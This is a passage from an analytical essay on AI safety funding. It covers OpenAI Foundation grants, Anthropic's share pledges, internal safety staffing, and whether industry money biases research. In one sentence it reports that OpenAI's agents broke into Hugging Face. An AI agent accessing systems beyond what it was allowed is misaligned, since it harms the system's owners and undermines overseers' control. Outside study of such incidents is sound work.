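| Announced in 2026 | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| April | Research on Alzheimer's disease | $100 million |
| May | Jobs and the economy | $250 million |
| June | AI resilience | More than $130 million, which the Foundation was still finalising |
| September | Public datasets for health research | More than $125 million |
| October | Community nonprofits, arts and local journalism | $50 million |

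The April and May figures come from *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026), and the June figure comes from *Resilience in the age of AI* (Zaremba). *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced the September grants, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) announced the October grants. Resilience accounts for about a fifth of the $655 million in the table. It covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and the safety of AI models, but also the effects of AI on young people, so the share for AGI risk is less than a fifth, unless the Foundation has approved more since June.

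Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the resilience programme, writes that the company's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. He now considers alignment only one part of the problem, and compares AI to fire and electricity, which became safe once societies had building codes, fire departments and independent testing. "There is no way to align fire," he told Heath. Better air filters and more secure hospitals would help regardless of OpenAI's motives. But the programme also suits a company that wants to keep developing AI, since most of it prepares other people for powerful AI without requiring OpenAI to slow down. The exception is Zaremba's plan to fund independent institutions that evaluate models.

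The OpenAI Foundation could afford to give much more. At the end of 2025 its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion, more than the assets of any other American charity, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It awarded only $41 million that year. Don Howard, who heads a Californian foundation, called its early grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money" in The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, so it is exempt from the American law that requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their assets each year. If the law applied, it would have to pay out more than $8 billion a year.

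Defenders of OpenAI's nonprofit can point out that it had only about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025. The rest of its wealth is a stake in a company that hasn't listed its shares. Newsday reports that the nonprofit's annual expenses fell from $51 million to $3.3 million after OpenAI created its for-profit business in 2019. Its giving has grown very quickly from that low base.

A more lasting problem is that the Foundation's wealth comes from its stake in OpenAI. If the Foundation used its safety veto and this reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, it would lose at least $14 billion, over 100 times its first resilience grants. Directors could hesitate to use the veto for unselfish reasons, such as wanting to spend that money on curing Alzheimer's.

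### Anthropic's share pledges

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, or about $112 billion at the offer price. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that staff had also pledged shares worth billions, and that the company would match their donations. He was discussing the concentration of wealth, and did not say how much would go to work on AGI risk.

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects fortunes from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan (2026) notes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Only Anthropic has done so.

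Giving away 80% of a fortune is a large sacrifice that a founder who cared only about money wouldn't make, but it doesn't remove the incentive to grow the company. A founder who believes the donations will save lives has an extra reason to want a high share price, and can see delaying a model as taking money from a good cause.

### Spending inside the companies

Companies also employ their own safety researchers, so grants are probably the smaller part of what the industry spends on safety. Zaremba says only that AI companies are investing "substantial resources" in model safety. OpenAI made the best-known commitment to a fixed share when it promised 20% of its computing power, but its Superalignment team got a small fraction of that.

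Staff numbers give a rough idea. The team's 25 or so members were roughly 3% of OpenAI's employees. Other teams, such as those that tested new models, also worked on safety, so the full share of staff was higher.

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of CSET, used a machine-learning classifier to sort a large database of research articles by subject, and found that about 2% of AI articles published between 2017 and 2022 dealt with safety. This figure covers the whole field, including universities. For the companies, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) identifies 80 papers on developing AI safely that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorts them by approach.

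Counting papers is a poor way to measure spending, because a paper can take two people one month or twenty people a full year. Companies may also keep some safety work secret to avoid helping attackers, and they may publish other work because it makes them look careful.

There is also no agreed definition of safety work. In 2017, Paul Christiano, Amodei and others showed how to train an AI system on people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better, so that systems could pursue goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT follow instructions, which helped turn a text predictor into a product that hundreds of millions of people use. This alignment research proved so commercially valuable that it could be classed as either safety work or product development.

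In a hypothetical company with 1,000 researchers, 50 do safety work with no commercial use, and another 150 do work that makes the product both safer and better. The company can accurately say that 20% of its researchers work on safety, and a critic can accurately say 5%. The critic's number is a better test of concern, because an indifferent company would have hired the other 150 anyway. Labels don't settle what counts as safety work either. THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026) notes that Google's research fellowships include safety work that Google doesn't always describe as alignment.

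### How the grants compare with spending on AI

The identifiable grants are tiny next to the cost of developing AI. A generous total would include:

- the AI Safety Fund, at $10 million
- the Alignment Project, at £27 million, or about $36 million
- the OpenAI Foundation's first resilience grants, at $130 million
- a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, which Stan reports

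Together they come to $212 million. For the other side of the comparison, about $71 billion of the commitments that Zinner counted at Anthropic falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. The ratio is

$212 million ÷ $71 billion ≈ 0.3%,

or about $3 in grants for every $1,000 that Anthropic has to pay. This flatters the grants, because some of them cover several years and the $71 billion is one company's bill for one year. On the other hand, part of that bill pays for serving customers and not for developing new models.

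The ratio also leaves out what the companies spend on their own safety work, which could easily exceed all the grants on the list combined. If Anthropic put 5% of that $71 billion into safety research, it would spend about $3.6 billion, 17 times the grant total.

Some of the gifts are very small relative to the donor's income. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) links to a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in November. At that rate, the company takes about 80 minutes to earn the $7.5 million it promised the Alignment Project.

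### Whether the money buys influence

Researchers who take industry money can reply that few others offered any. Donors with stakes in AI companies have also paid for work that embarrassed those companies. Redwood was one of two organisations that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Future of Life Institute, which Musk helped establish with $10 million, gave his company xAI a failing grade in 2026. By then it no longer needed Musk's money, because Vitalik Buterin had given it cryptocurrency valued at about $665 million in 2021.

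Stan argues that if the money for outside scrutiny comes from AI shares, it rises and falls with their price. A crash would leave watchdogs short of funds just when struggling companies were most tempted to cut corners. A nonprofit that campaigns for a long pause is also asking donors who hold those shares to support something that could make them much poorer. Moskovitz and Tallinn may be quite willing to do that, but a cautious director could still tone down a report without being asked.

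Donors have more obvious influence over which questions researchers study. OpenAI's fellowship prioritises "agentic oversight" and "high-severity misuse domains", which are worthwhile subjects that also matter to a company selling agents. In August, OpenAI gave $1 million to 14 policy projects at think tanks and other organisations. Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, reports that OpenAI had asked for the proposals in one of its policy documents. A proposal on how to break up OpenAI would presumably have been less likely to receive funding.

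Delaney, Guest and Williams found a similar problem inside the companies. They found few or no papers on some approaches, such as studying how interacting AI systems might cause harm, and they didn't expect commercial incentives to fill these gaps. This is an argument for outside funding, but only if someone other than the companies sets its priorities.

A good funding contract can protect researchers' conclusions better than their choice of questions. When OpenAI promised $2 million in November for research on AI and children, the terms let the research teams control their conclusions and publish negative findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). A team with those rights can report that a chatbot harms children, but it may still hesitate to do so if it hopes for another grant.

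Most evidence on how common such dependence is comes from universities. For *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla searched public information about computer science faculty at four leading universities. Among the AI researchers whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies. The funding was widespread, but the study doesn't show that it changed anyone's findings. A company might fund the best researchers, who would have reached the same conclusions without its money.

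A better study would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, and check whether the winners later criticised the donor less. Researchers could start with the AI Safety Fund's hundred or so proposals, though with a sample that small they could detect only a large effect.

### The comparison with tobacco

The Abdallas compare technology companies with tobacco companies, which spent decades paying for research. Strong evidence links tobacco money to favourable conclusions. Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking wasn't harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75.

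The comparison with tobacco companies partly holds. They paid for a lot of respectable science, including work on causes of disease other than smoking, and could then present themselves as responsible sponsors of research. An AI company gets the same benefit from funding work on alignment or Alzheimer's, even if every resulting paper is excellent.

The comparison fails because tobacco companies needed doubt about whether their product was dangerous, whereas AI companies are paying people to look for dangers in theirs, and some of those people have found them. If the money biases safety research, it is more likely to favour the conclusion that the danger is serious but that the companies now working on it can manage it. Barnes and Bero's method would miss that bias, because it sorted articles only by whether they found harm. A similar study of AI would have to record what each article recommends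 and test whether researchers with industry money are less likely to recommend that companies stop.

AI researchers also depend on companies for access to some of what they study, whereas tobacco researchers could buy cigarettes in a shop. Someone studying AI can download an open-weight model or pay to use a commercial one, but needs a company's permission to examine its unreleased models, which are the ones most relevant to AGI risk. Even a researcher who takes no money from the industry may therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with it.
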